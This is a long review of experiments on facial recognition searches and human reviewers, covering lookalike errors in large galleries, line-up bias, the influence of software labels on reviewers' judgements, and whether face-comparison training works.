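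The four algorithms were about equally accurate, each missing no more than 1 percent of true matches at any of these thresholds, but some made mistakes that were harder to spot. In the strictest band, d' ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm to 1.44 for another. The published values imply that volunteers accepted about 17 percent of the false pairs from each of the two best algorithms, 24 percent from the third and 29 percent from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider how easy an algorithm's mistakes are to spot, as well as the usual accuracy figures.

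The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment is a weak basis for ranking the products. Hundreds of people took part, but they judged only 39 different pairs of faces, and each band included only three false pairs from each algorithm. One unusually close lookalike could change an algorithm's result considerably. A buyer would need many more false matches, preferably from their own gallery, to tell which product makes mistakes that staff can catch.

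The overall acceptance rates are uncertain for other reasons. Choosing the hardest pairs in each band raised them. The sharp, front-facing photographs probably lowered them, as did the mix of nine false pairs to three true ones, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". A database of about 2,000 people also contains fewer close lookalikes than one of several million, and the researchers could not find enough pairs to test thresholds stricter than one in a million. For a detective searching a national gallery with a blurred still, 21 percent is more likely to be too low than too high, unless a trained examiner makes the comparison.

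### Why software's best lookalikes fool people

Roddel (2026) describes a University of Notre Dame study that compared commercial and open-source software with the judgement of 4,000 people and found that people and software generally agree on which faces are similar. This suggests that reviewers will find it harder to reject a stranger with a high similarity score than one with a low score.

A threshold or a ranking therefore removes many of the strangers whom a person would have rejected too. Those who remain match on the features that the software measures, many of which people also rely on. To reject them, the reviewer has to find a difference that the software ignored or underweighted. Volunteers still did this for 79 percent of the false pairs in the strictest band.

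Comparison with the Glasgow Face Matching Test gives some idea of how effective this selection is. The latest version of the test uses difficult pairs found with older open-source software, expert review and ratings from ordinary people. People's d' on its various forms is between 1.64 and 1.75, close to the result for the middle band in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. In that experiment's strictest band, where commercial software had selected the false pairs by score alone, d' fell to 1.24.

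A comparison in the passport study fits the same explanation. Participants were right 52 percent of the time with applicants who were not white and 48 percent with white applicants, although people usually do worse with faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so White and colleagues suggest that the software could choose from a much larger pool when it looked for strangers who resembled a white applicant. They had not planned the comparison and the difference is small, so this is only suggestive. But it agrees with the finding that the number of people in the gallery from the same demographic group has the greatest effect on search accuracy.

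### A line-up built around a search result

A witness who looks at a police line-up makes a similar comparison, except that one of the two faces is in her memory. In the United States, a detective typically places the suspect's photograph among five fillers, photographs of people the police know to be innocent. The police know the witness is wrong if she picks a filler, but they may arrest an innocent suspect if she picks him.

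Argueta and colleagues tested what happens when the suspect comes from a face search that has failed to find the offender. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and had them learn a man's face. Each student held one photograph of him and sorted eight others into two piles, four of him and four of other men. Students could continue only once the piles were right, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six photographs in turn and said whether each showed the man they had studied. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The instructions came from those that police and prosecutors use in Portland, Oregon.

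Each student did this for six different men. Every version of a man's line-up had the same five fillers. The sixth photograph showed either the man himself or the top-ranked stranger from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 booking photographs.

| Sixth photograph | Picked it | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
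| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photographs | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

In a fair line-up, students should pick an innocent suspect no more often than an average filler. With the two smaller galleries, they picked the lookalike about 1.3 times as often, which is close to fair. With the largest, they picked him 2.4 times as often. The students also became more willing to choose somebody. They picked a face in 62.5 percent of the line-ups with the strongest lookalikes, nearly as often as when the right man was there.

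Increasing the gallery tenfold, from 500 to 5,000 photographs, made almost no difference to the wrong picks, but a further fivefold increase, to 25,000, more than doubled them. The software's average similarity scores for the lookalikes followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.41. Perhaps a lookalike has to resemble the real person very closely to fool someone who has just studied the real face.

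Chance could also have contributed, because the students saw lookalikes from the largest gallery for only six men. They picked these lookalikes in 21 of 104 line-ups, or 20 percent. Given the statistical tests, random variation in the students' answers is unlikely to explain the increase, but six different faces might have produced a larger or smaller one. The researchers also had to take the largest gallery from a later version of the photograph collection. The direction of the effect is credible because the similarity scores also rose, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

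Argueta and colleagues note that police in one Michigan case searched about 49 million photographs, and they expect the effect to be much stronger with a gallery that large. Their reasoning is sound, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a near-double, but they have not tested the prediction.

They also report, on weaker evidence, that larger galleries made witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Students who picked someone rated their confidence at 5.8 on average with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest galleries was statistically significant, and the averages include students who picked fillers. When the right man was in the line-up, those who picked someone gave an average of 7.5, so confidence was still some indication of accuracy.

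The students had advantages over most witnesses. They studied several clear photographs at close range and waited only a minute before the line-up, whereas a shop worker may glimpse a thief for a few seconds and not see a line-up until weeks later. A poorer memory would probably lead to more mistakes overall, but it might not lead more witnesses to pick the lookalike, because a witness who remembers little of the face has less reason to choose him over the fillers.

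Hair seems to have strongly influenced the students' judgments. They hesitated over, and sometimes rejected, real photographs of the man when he had braids in one and closely cropped hair in another. A suspect who happens to have the offender's haircut may therefore be at greater risk of misidentification, regardless of how similar the software rates their faces.

All the men in the photographs were African American, the largest group in the collection. The researchers used one group so that only the number of photographs would vary, and they did not record the students' race. The experiment therefore can't show how the effect differs between groups, or how much of the students' difficulty came from judging faces of a race other than their own.

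The experiment also left out the examiner who, in many police forces, chooses from the candidate list before any line-up. Argueta and colleagues doubt that including this step would change their conclusion, because in a large gallery all the top candidates look more like the offender. That seems too pessimistic, given how many more lookalikes the passport examiners rejected than other people did. An examiner who rejects the whole list prevents the line-up. But if she picks the wrong man, the witness will see someone who looks enough like the offender to get past both the software and a specialist.

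### How much a witness's choice adds

When police find a suspect through a face search, the software has already selected him for his resemblance to the offender. Even though a witness saw the offender in person, her choice of that suspect is weaker evidence than it would be if police had found him another way.

Suppose an informant gives police the wrong name, for reasons unrelated to the man's appearance. He has no reason to look more like the offender than the lineup fillers do, so if the witness picks him, it is mostly by bad luck. If the wrong man comes from a face search instead, the witness is more likely to pick him because the search selected him for his resemblance to the offender. This is true even if she is honest and careful and knows nothing about the search.

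The Notre Dame students picked the right man 54.9 percent of the time and a lookalike from the smallest gallery 8.2 percent of the time, so a pick would multiply the odds that the suspect is the offender by roughly 6.7. With the largest gallery, the factor is only 2.7. In the earlier example of a national search that produced one offender and 40 lookalikes, a candidate chosen at random had a 2.4 percent chance of being the offender. A witness's pick would raise that to 14 percent using the factor for the smallest gallery and to 6 percent using the factor for the largest. If a gallery were so large that witnesses picked the lookalike as often as the real offender, a pick would not change the odds.

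A detective can't simply multiply the factor for a witness's identification by the factor for a reviewer's approval, because a lookalike who fools the reviewer is more likely than other lookalikes to fool the witness.

Students failed to pick the right man in 45 percent of the line-ups that included him, and failed to pick the strongest lookalikes in 80 percent of the line-ups that included them. So when a witness picks a filler or nobody, the odds that the suspect is guilty fall by almost half. Police who count a pick as evidence for the match should therefore count a failure to pick the suspect as evidence against it.

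Choosing better fillers would solve only part of the problem. Of the 5,000 photographs in the gallery, the fillers in the experiment ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to the man, so the strongest lookalikes had an obvious advantage over them. More similar fillers would spread the wrong picks more evenly and protect an innocent suspect. But fillers who look too much like the suspect make the task harder and lead witnesses to pick them more often, a drawback discussed in earlier work by Bergold and Heaton.

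The order in which police gather evidence makes a larger difference. American Psychological Association guidelines recommend that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect somebody before putting him in a line-up, and Indiana now requires evidence beyond the face search. In the earlier example, phone records that placed the candidate near the scene raised his chance of being the offender from 2.4 to 69 percent. If a witness then picked him from a line-up, even the weaker factor of 2.7 would raise it to about 86 percent, compared with 6 percent without the phone records.

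## Experiments on how the machine's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

A passport officer or a constable beside a live camera usually sees the software's answer along with the faces, either as an alert or through the order of a candidate list. To measure how that answer affects people's judgement, psychologists show the same pairs of faces to different people. One person sees a pair labelled "same", another sees it labelled "different", and a third sees it with no label. Because everyone judges the same faces, any consistent difference in their judgements comes from the label.

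### Right and wrong labels

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, used this design to imitate an officer supervising automatic passport gates. They ran three experiments, each with 30 students who judged 210 pairs of faces. Only 15 of the pairs showed two different people, because impostors are rare at a border. Each pair had a green "same", red "different" or yellow "unresolved" label. The labels were right for 60 percent of the pairs, wrong for 20 percent and unresolved for the rest.

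The students knew that some labels were wrong. The researchers told them to ignore the labels in the first experiment and to check each pair carefully before deciding in the second.

| Instruction and type of pair | Accuracy with right label | With "unresolved" | With wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels: same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels: different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
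| Check the labels: same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels: different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels influenced the students even when they tried to ignore them, and more so when they tried to check them, as an officer at a gate has to do. The last row matters most for security. With a correct label, the students caught only slightly more impostors than with no label, but with a wrong label they missed more than half.

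In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann gave the students reason to trust the labels by providing feedback during the first third of the task and showing no wrong labels until the final third. In that final third, students were less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones, by 25 percentage points on pairs showing the same person and 39 points on pairs showing different people. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the final third. But over both kinds of pair, students made significantly more errors with wrong labels than in the first experiment.

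Border officers work in conditions closer to those of the third experiment than to those of the first two. A quarter of the definite answers in the first two experiments were wrong, so the students had good reason to doubt them. An officer may see thousands of right answers before the first wrong one, and may have to watch up to seven gates at once.

### Less attention, or a different cut-off?

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the students in the third experiment might have attended to the labels instead of the faces. In that case, their sensitivity (d') should fall. If the labels instead move the students' cut-off (c), d' should stay the same.

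Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the two explanations on 376 volunteers in Maryland, excluding 33 who misjudged photographs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. Some saw only the faces, while others read that a computer or a person had already judged each pair. The researchers had invented these judgements, and labelled each pair "same" for half of the readers and "different" for the other half.

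| Label | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The cut-off (c) differs between the two labels by more than the margins of error, but sensitivity (d') does not. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels moved the cut-off and did not change sensitivity. This is the better of the two explanations, though d' was lowest with the label "same", and a test with 12 pairs could easily miss a small loss of sensitivity.

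A reviewer whose cut-off has moved may study both faces with care and still accept a match that she would have rejected without the label. Telling staff to look harder at the faces may therefore not correct the error, though it could have helped if the labels had distracted them.

The effect was modest, and a bias of this size weakens the officers' check but leaves most of its value. Every alert in live scanning amounts to a label reading "same", so the second row of the table applies. In the earlier example of 9 true alerts and 10 false ones, if reviewers passed alerts at the volunteers' rates without a label, the share of correct alerts would rise from 47 to 77 percent. At the volunteers' rates with the label "same", it would rise to 72 percent.

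Labels from a person had the same effect as labels from a computer. Either source changed volunteers' acceptance of false pairs by 8 to 9 points, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18 percent) than a computer's (8 percent). A second officer who hears the first officer's conclusion before looking at the pictures is therefore open to the same bias as one who reads the software's answer.

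### When part of the face is missing

Prompted by the pandemic, the same laboratory tested what happens when reviewers can see less of a face. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 150 people and covered the lower half of one face in each pair with a grey digital mask. In a second study, with 497 people, they also told one group that the software was right 65 percent of the time and another that it was right 95 percent of the time. The software's answers were right half of the time in both studies.

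| Faces and stated accuracy | False pairs accepted with label "different" | False pairs accepted with label "same" | Difference in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks, none stated | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Masks, none stated | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Masks, 65% | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Masks, 95% | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

Masks more than doubled the influence of the label. They also reduced accuracy from about 80 percent to between 63 and 70 percent, but in the first study people's average confidence was 1.88 both with and without masks, on a scale where 3 meant absolute certainty. Asking reviewers how sure they are may therefore not alert a supervisor that the picture was too poor to judge. Barragan and colleagues tested only masks, but a dark or blurred still also removes detail, and reviewers may rely on the software in the same way.

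Stating the software's accuracy reduced the difference in c, and Barragan and colleagues recommend that training make reviewers aware of its errors. Most of the change came from pairs labelled "different", which people accepted more often when they had an accuracy figure. An officer beside a live camera never sees those pairs, so the results are less encouraging for anyone who reviews alerts. When the label was "same", people with an accuracy figure still accepted 29 or 32 percent of false pairs, compared with 33 percent for people without one. The comparison is also between two studies with different participants, and only the group that read "65 percent" had a significantly smaller difference in c than the people in the first study.

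### Scores compared with yes-or-no answers

When researchers invent the machine's labels, the errors fall on arbitrary pairs of faces, whereas real software makes its mistakes on lookalikes. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, by Melina Mueller and her colleagues, describes experiments that used a modern algorithm's real output. The researchers assembled 160 pairs of men's faces to reflect the ethnic mix of London, and recruited participants who lived there. Sixteen of the pairs showed different people. The algorithm got every pair right, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests.

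Participants judged each pair first without the software's output and then with it. Fifty-four participants saw a similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold, and the other 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Both groups became better at telling true pairs from false ones, by about the same amount. But people who saw yes-or-no answers were more inclined to answer "same", so they missed more impostors. People who saw scores changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. The yes-or-no group couldn't tell a clear match from a borderline one, so they changed their confidence equally for both. Mueller and her colleagues recommend always showing users the score.

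Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. In it, 111 people judged the same pairs without help from software, and their cut-off did not differ significantly from that of the yes-or-no group. The group with scores leaned less towards "same" than either of the other two. People drift towards "same" anyway when nine pairs in ten are true matches, so the scores may have reduced that drift, and the yes-or-no answers may have added little to it.

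The algorithm made no errors in these experiments, so they can't show how people react when it gives a lookalike a high score, which is the case that should worry a detective.

### Scores, list order and criminal records

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the American public to act as facial examiners online. Participants compared a surveillance picture from a real investigation with photographs of three similar-looking men, which the researchers had found on the internet. All three men were presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned them invented scores of 98, 90 and 84.

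Participants rated the man with a score of 98 as most similar to the offender, at an average of 4.21 on a scale of 1 to 7. The men with scores of 90 and 84 averaged 3.58 and 3.20. But the scores had no detectable effect on whom participants accused. Among the 110 people who picked somebody, the three men received 34.5, 31.8 and 33.6 percent of the choices.

In a second task, with a different offender and three other men, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with notes about each man's past, again assigned at random.

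| Note about the man | Similarity, out of 7 | Share of the 84 people who picked somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes, recently paroled | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Already in prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Had served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Here the effect was strong on choices but weak on ratings. The overall effect of the notes on ratings fell just short of significance, though participants did rate the man with a record as significantly more similar than the man from the Coast Guard.

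The two tasks also differed in the men's race, so comparing them doesn't establish that a criminal record is more dangerous than a score. All the men in the first task were White and all those in the second were Black, while most of the participants were White. The second task may have been harder for the White participants, and difficult judgements are more open to bias. In the first task, the man with a score of 98 also always came first and the man with 84 last, so the ratings could reflect the order of the list as much as the scores.

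Participants also paid little attention. Afterwards, they had to say which of six statements about the men were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude the rest, but kept them after seeing how many had failed. Inattention usually makes an effect look smaller, so the scores might have influenced more careful participants. It may also explain why 22 people accused a man who was in prison at the time. Being in prison is the kind of evidence that clears a suspect, but they either did not read about it closely or took it as a sign of bad character.

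The order of a candidate list can influence even trained specialists. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) ran fingerprint searches, shuffled the resulting candidate lists and gave them to examiners. As Stewart and Kukucka describe the results, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. Spending longest on the first print makes sense in ordinary casework, because the software's ranking is usually well founded, but it becomes dangerous when that print is a similar one from someone else. The FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004 also began with a fingerprint search.

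Case details affect specialists as well. In a study by Dror and Charlton (2006), fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after being falsely told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one direct comparison of forensic experts with novices, in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

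### Overruling a machine that is right

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock (2023) told people how accurate a simulated system was, then gave them its answers. The system was based on a real algorithm, with a few errors added. In two of their experiments, with 101 people in all, average accuracy rose from 76 percent without help to 85 percent with it, but the system alone was right on 97.6 percent of the pairs.

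*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports a follow-up in which 160 people judged 40 pairs alone and 40 more with a system that was right on 38 of them. Accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 percent with the system's help, still below the system's own 95 percent. Everyone in the analysis had correctly recalled that figure, but 127 of the 160 had predicted they would score below 95 percent with the system's help, even though they could have guaranteed that score by copying its answers.

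The published averages imply that a typical person corrected 1.1 of the system's two errors and overruled about 2.6 of its 38 right answers. Trust affected both numbers. People who trusted the system gained more from it overall but also let more of its errors through. Without seeing its answer, people correctly judged about 78 percent of the pairs it had misjudged. When the wrong answer was on the screen, accuracy on these pairs was 53 percent among people who trusted the system and 67 percent among those who did not.

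Reviewers may not do much better when the system's mistakes are obvious. In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock put the system's errors either on pairs that people find easy or on pairs that they find hard, and assisted accuracy was the same. This counts against the advice of Edakoth and colleagues to buy software whose mistakes are easy to spot, although a few errors among many pairs would not change overall accuracy much in either case.

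Despite these results, a reviewer can still be useful to police when the software is often wrong. A person who corrects 55 percent of wrong answers and overrules 7 percent of right ones reduces total errors when more than about 11 percent of the answers she sees are wrong. In the live-scanning example, more than half of the alerts were false, so she would help a great deal. At a passport gate where the software is wrong once in a thousand times, she would introduce many more errors than she corrected. These estimates assume that her two rates stay the same in both places, which the research on rare targets makes doubtful. They also count all errors equally, whereas a police force may well prefer letting several wanted people pass to arresting one innocent person.

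### Judging first and seeing the answer later

If the software's answer moves the reviewer's cut-off, an obvious remedy is to have her record a judgement before she sees that answer. Stewart and Kukucka recommend, but did not test, a version of this called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner starts with the images alone, receives other relevant information later and documents every change of mind.

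All participants in the London experiments judged each pair before they saw the output, so there was no comparison group. Mueller and her colleagues tracked these first judgements and found that the group given yes-or-no answers quickly became more willing to say "same", while the group given scores did so only gradually. Both groups saw the same faces, so the machine's answers to earlier pairs seem to have affected how people judged the next pair, even before they saw its answer to that one. Recording the first judgement would at least show an investigator or a court when the reviewer had changed her mind.

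With alerts, a force would find it hard to hide the software's answer from the officer, who sees a pair only if the software has reported a match. The force would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected. For candidate lists, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding the faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as people who died before it. Choosing one of these faces would be a known mistake, so over many searches the force would learn each reviewer's error rate. Stewart and Kukucka cite proposals for this in other forensic fields but no trial of it with face searches.

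### Hiding scores, shuffling lists and withholding case details

Stewart and Kukucka would hide scores from reviewers, at least until they have recorded a decision, while Mueller and her colleagues would always show them. Neither experiment settles the question. Stewart and Kukucka had no group without scores, and their scores were random, so they could not have helped participants. Mueller and her colleagues compared scores with yes-or-no answers from software that was always right. A better test would use real scores, including some high scores for lookalikes, and compare people who see them with people who don't.

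The two recommendations may also suit different jobs. An officer at a passport gate already knows whether the software reported a match, and a score tells her how close the decision was. A reviewer with a candidate list can compare all the faces without knowing their scores.

Dror and colleagues shuffled lists to expose examiners' bias towards the first print. The examiners still favoured the first print in shuffled lists, which suggests that shuffling would not remove the bias. It would only stop the first print from being the one the software ranked highest. Shuffling could still be useful when two reviewers receive the same candidates in different orders, since they would be less likely to make the same mistake. However, the right face would often be far down the list, which matters when the list has 243 faces.

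The evidence for withholding case details is stronger, though indirect. Dror and Charlton's examiners reached different conclusions about identical prints after hearing about a confession or an alibi, and random notes about criminal records affected whom people accused. A reviewer needs some facts, such as the dates of the two photographs, but she can compare faces without knowing that a suspect is on parole. The detective should still investigate a prison record that gives the suspect an alibi. If the reviewer has already considered that record, the detective may count it twice, as an alibi and as a failed match.

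The same reasoning supports blind verification, in which a colleague repeats the comparison without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion. Howard and colleagues did not test that procedure, but they showed that even a stranger's answer of "same" or "different" shifts people's cut-offs.

### Averaging two separate judgements

A more radical remedy is never to show the reviewer the software's answer, and to combine her answer with the software's using a formula. She rates how likely the pair is to show the same person. The computer converts its similarity score to her scale and averages the two numbers. If she leans slightly towards "same" and the software's score is very low, the combined answer is "different".

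Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested this on existing data from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students, who had rated 84 pairs. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen true pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

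The algorithm alone scored 0.947. When the researchers averaged its ratings with those of each person in turn, the mean score was 0.962, but 18 of the 73 combinations scored lower than the algorithm alone because some people were too inaccurate to help. The mean rose to 0.969 when the researchers averaged only with people whose accuracy was within 0.092 of the algorithm's and otherwise used the algorithm's ratings alone.

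A person who is less accurate than the software can still help improve on its results if the gap is small enough, because the two don't always make errors on the same pairs and each can offset some of the other's. The method preserves this advantage because the person judges without seeing the software's answer.

The gain from choosing partners is probably somewhat exaggerated. Phillips and colleagues found the best limit, 0.092, with the same data they used to measure the benefit. On a second test, with 184 people, 20 pairs and a different algorithm, the best limit was 0.188, about twice as large. Averaging with everybody on that test gave a mean of 0.944, lower than the algorithm's 0.958. An agency that adopted the method would have to test each reviewer first and set its own limit using pictures like those in its casework.

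The algorithm in the main test dates from 2015. Current software makes so few mistakes with clear photographs that most reviewers would fall outside the limit, and the formula would use the software's rating alone. Averaging can help more with poor images, on which both software and people make more errors. Like any review of the same images, it would do little to protect an innocent man who closely resembles the offender.

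## Studies of training, selection and practice

Averaging a reviewer's answer with the software's helps only if she is accurate enough, and organisations usually try to make their staff accurate by sending them on a course. A course for people who review matches can teach four quite different things:

- how to compare two faces, for instance by looking for a mole that appears in only one picture
- what a similarity score and a threshold mean
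- how to resist the software's suggestion
- what to do before acting on a match, such as checking an alibi before applying for a warrant

An officer can master one of these skills and know nothing about the others. For example, an officer who is excellent at comparing faces could still arrest a lookalike because nobody told her to look for other evidence. Most of the research has been on face comparison.

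### Passport officers with years of practice

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, ran their first test at the desks of the Sydney passport office, with 30 officers and 34 students playing the applicants. The officer typed a code number from each student's card into a laptop, which then showed a photograph for ten seconds, either of that student or of another who looked similar. The students did not know which photograph the officer was seeing, so their behaviour could not reveal whether it was genuine. Officers rejected 6 percent of the genuine photographs and accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent ones.

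Checking faces at a real counter is harder in some ways. In the study, the genuine photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each impostor's photograph from just 17 students of the same sex. Someone who travels on another person's passport can look for a closer likeness.

The officers in the study had on average more than eight years in the job, and a few had over twenty. Those with longer service were no more accurate, either at the desks or in two later tests with pairs of photographs. In one test, officers took much longer over each pair than students but were slightly more accurate on only one of the four kinds of pair. In the other test, the Glasgow Face Matching Test, officers scored 79 percent, compared with 81 percent for the general public.

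All but three of the 49 officers had taken a short course that taught them to break a face into parts and compare each part. Three was too few for the researchers to compare untrained officers with trained ones. But even with the course and years of practice, the officers did no better than the public on a standard test.

White and colleagues suggest that officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. An officer who lets an impostor through will probably never hear about it, and may continue to believe the job is easy.

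### Repeating the task

Practice alone may make people worse at rejecting lookalikes. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people in the United States take the same test of 80 pairs three times in one sitting, which averaged 23 minutes. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but correct rejections of pairs showing different people fell from 78.7 percent on the first attempt to 69.5 percent on the third, while accuracy on pairs showing the same person rose from 85 to 92 percent.

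Their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart stayed the same, so they had become more willing to answer "same". A second group of 83 people took the test once a week for three weeks, and their correct rejections fell only from 77.3 to 74.6 percent. The larger drop within a single sitting suggests that time on the task matters more than having seen the faces before. A reviewer who works through candidate lists all afternoon may accept lookalikes that she would have rejected earlier, although the experiment was too short to show how far the drift would go.

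In the same data, Carragher and Hancock averaged the three answers that each person in the single-sitting group gave to a pair, which raised accuracy from 81.8 to 84 percent. Averaging the answers of three different people raised it to 88.5 percent. The difference matters more for lookalikes. When one person's answers were averaged, 75.8 percent of the different-person pairs were rejected, fewer than with the first answer alone, because the later answers leaned towards "same". With three people's answers, 81.7 percent were rejected. A supervisor who doubts a match should therefore ask a colleague to look at the pictures rather than send them back to the same reviewer.

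### Before and after a professional course

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed the materials of eleven courses. Police, passport and border agencies in four countries ran nine of them, and a biometrics company ran two. All eleven taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half mentioned that unfamiliar faces are hard to compare, and only two referred to studies of error rates.

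The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses, alongside control groups who took other courses, such as one on workplace safety.

| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | None on any of three tests |
| Half-day class | 204 staff of an Australian agency | None on any of three tests |
| Three-day class | 32 British police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on two tests with clear photographs, none on pictures like those in casework |

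The half-day result is the most convincing because it comes from a large group of trainees who did this work professionally. Half had taken a course before, but the 99 who had not did no better. Yet 93 percent of the class believed they had improved, compared with 31 percent of a control group that had taken a course on resolving conflicts. Trainee feedback is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to keep paying for the class.

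The three-day class introduced police staff to the slow, systematic method of forensic examiners. Afterwards they scored 93 percent on the clear photographs of the Glasgow test. On pairs of one good photograph and one poor one, such as a still from a security camera, they scored 72 percent, while untrained students scored 71. Towler and colleagues suggest that the poor pictures may not have contained the details the trainees had learned to look for. If so, a longer course in the same method would not help with such pictures.

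With only 32 trainees, the study could have missed a small benefit. The researchers also tested people no later than the day after the course, so they could not measure what months of work under an experienced examiner might add. Many agencies treat attendance as proof of competence, and courts accept it as evidence of expertise, but the trainees' scores do not support this, at least for the short courses.

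### Six minutes on ears and moles

Feature-by-feature comparison might fail because trainees focus on the wrong features. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, based their approach on research on people who sort day-old chicks by sex. In that research, an expert explained which small feature to look at, and one minute of instruction then raised beginners' accuracy by nearly 40 percent, to the level of professionals.

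In an earlier study, Towler looked for the facial features most useful for identification by asking forensic examiners to rate how alike eleven features were in pairs of photographs. Their ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as moles and scars, best predicted whether the two pictures showed the same person. Untrained people said they relied more on the eyes and face shape.

The researchers put this knowledge into slides that took about six minutes to study. In the larger of two experiments, 121 people recruited online took the Glasgow test before and after one of three courses. Scores rose from 81 to 86 percent among those who learned about ears and marks, and did not improve among those who took an unrelated course. Scores fell from 81 to 74 percent among those who learned to rely on the mouth and the shape of the face, though 86 percent of that group thought the course had helped.

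The gain came from pairs showing different people, which makes the method attractive for checking matches. The slides also draw attention to small marks that the software may have lost when it shrank the picture. When one picture in each pair was of poor quality, overall accuracy did not rise significantly, but participants still got better at recognising when the two pictures showed different people.

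The benefit is modest, however. If the slides cut the share of false alerts that a reviewer approves from 20 to 15 percent, the share of her approved alerts that are right would rise from 76 to 81 percent in the earlier live-scanning example. Even this gain assumes that the training works on lookalikes from a large gallery. Towler and colleagues did not test that, and they did not test the training on anyone who compares faces for a living.

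Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) found qualified support for the method in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*. They covered the lower half of one face in each pair and gave the training slides to 46 people, whose accuracy rose from 72.2 to 75.8 percent. A control group stayed at about 72 percent. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and there was no clear gain on pairs of different people. Trained participants spent about 5.7 seconds on each pair instead of 4.5, a delay that would be easier to accommodate in a passport office than for a constable beside a live camera. It is not known how long the improvement lasts.

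Another experiment seems to contradict the advice about ears. Megreya and Bindemann (2018), in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, gave 60 students in Qatar a one-sentence instruction on which facial feature to compare. With Arab faces, accuracy rose from 82 to 90 percent among students told to compare eyebrows and fell from 83 to 75 percent among those told to compare ears. None of the instructions helped with Caucasian faces.

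The two sets of results may differ because Towler's slides used labelled pictures and worked examples to show people what to look for in an ear, while the students in Qatar only read the word "ears". The eyebrow finding also looks less useful for police. It came from pairs showing the same person, so it would not protect a lookalike from being misidentified, and Carragher and colleagues could not reproduce it with other photographs. The slides are the better choice for now, but an agency should test its staff before and after training, on the kind of pictures they work with, because trainees cannot tell whether they have improved.

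### Why baggage screeners learn more

Airports have had more success with training. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide which ones need a search. Studies cited in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found that screeners need computer-based training, first as recruits and then at intervals, to reach and maintain a high detection rate. International regulations require both initial and recurrent training.

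X-ray screening and chick sorting are easier to teach than face comparison, partly because trainees learn features they can use again. Many objects look very different in an X-ray. A knife lying end-on to the beam may appear as a short, thick line, and a recruit who has never seen one from that angle will probably miss it. Once she has learned the shape, she can look for it in every bag. Chick sorters can likewise use one feature to sort every chick. With faces, by contrast, beginners have fewer obvious gaps to fill because adults have looked at faces all their lives, and what a reviewer learns about one suspect's nose is of little use with the next suspect.

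Airports also give screeners feedback through threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn when they have missed one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives two further reasons for the practice: screeners see threats more often, which counters the tendency to miss rare targets, and the airport gets a record of each screener's performance.

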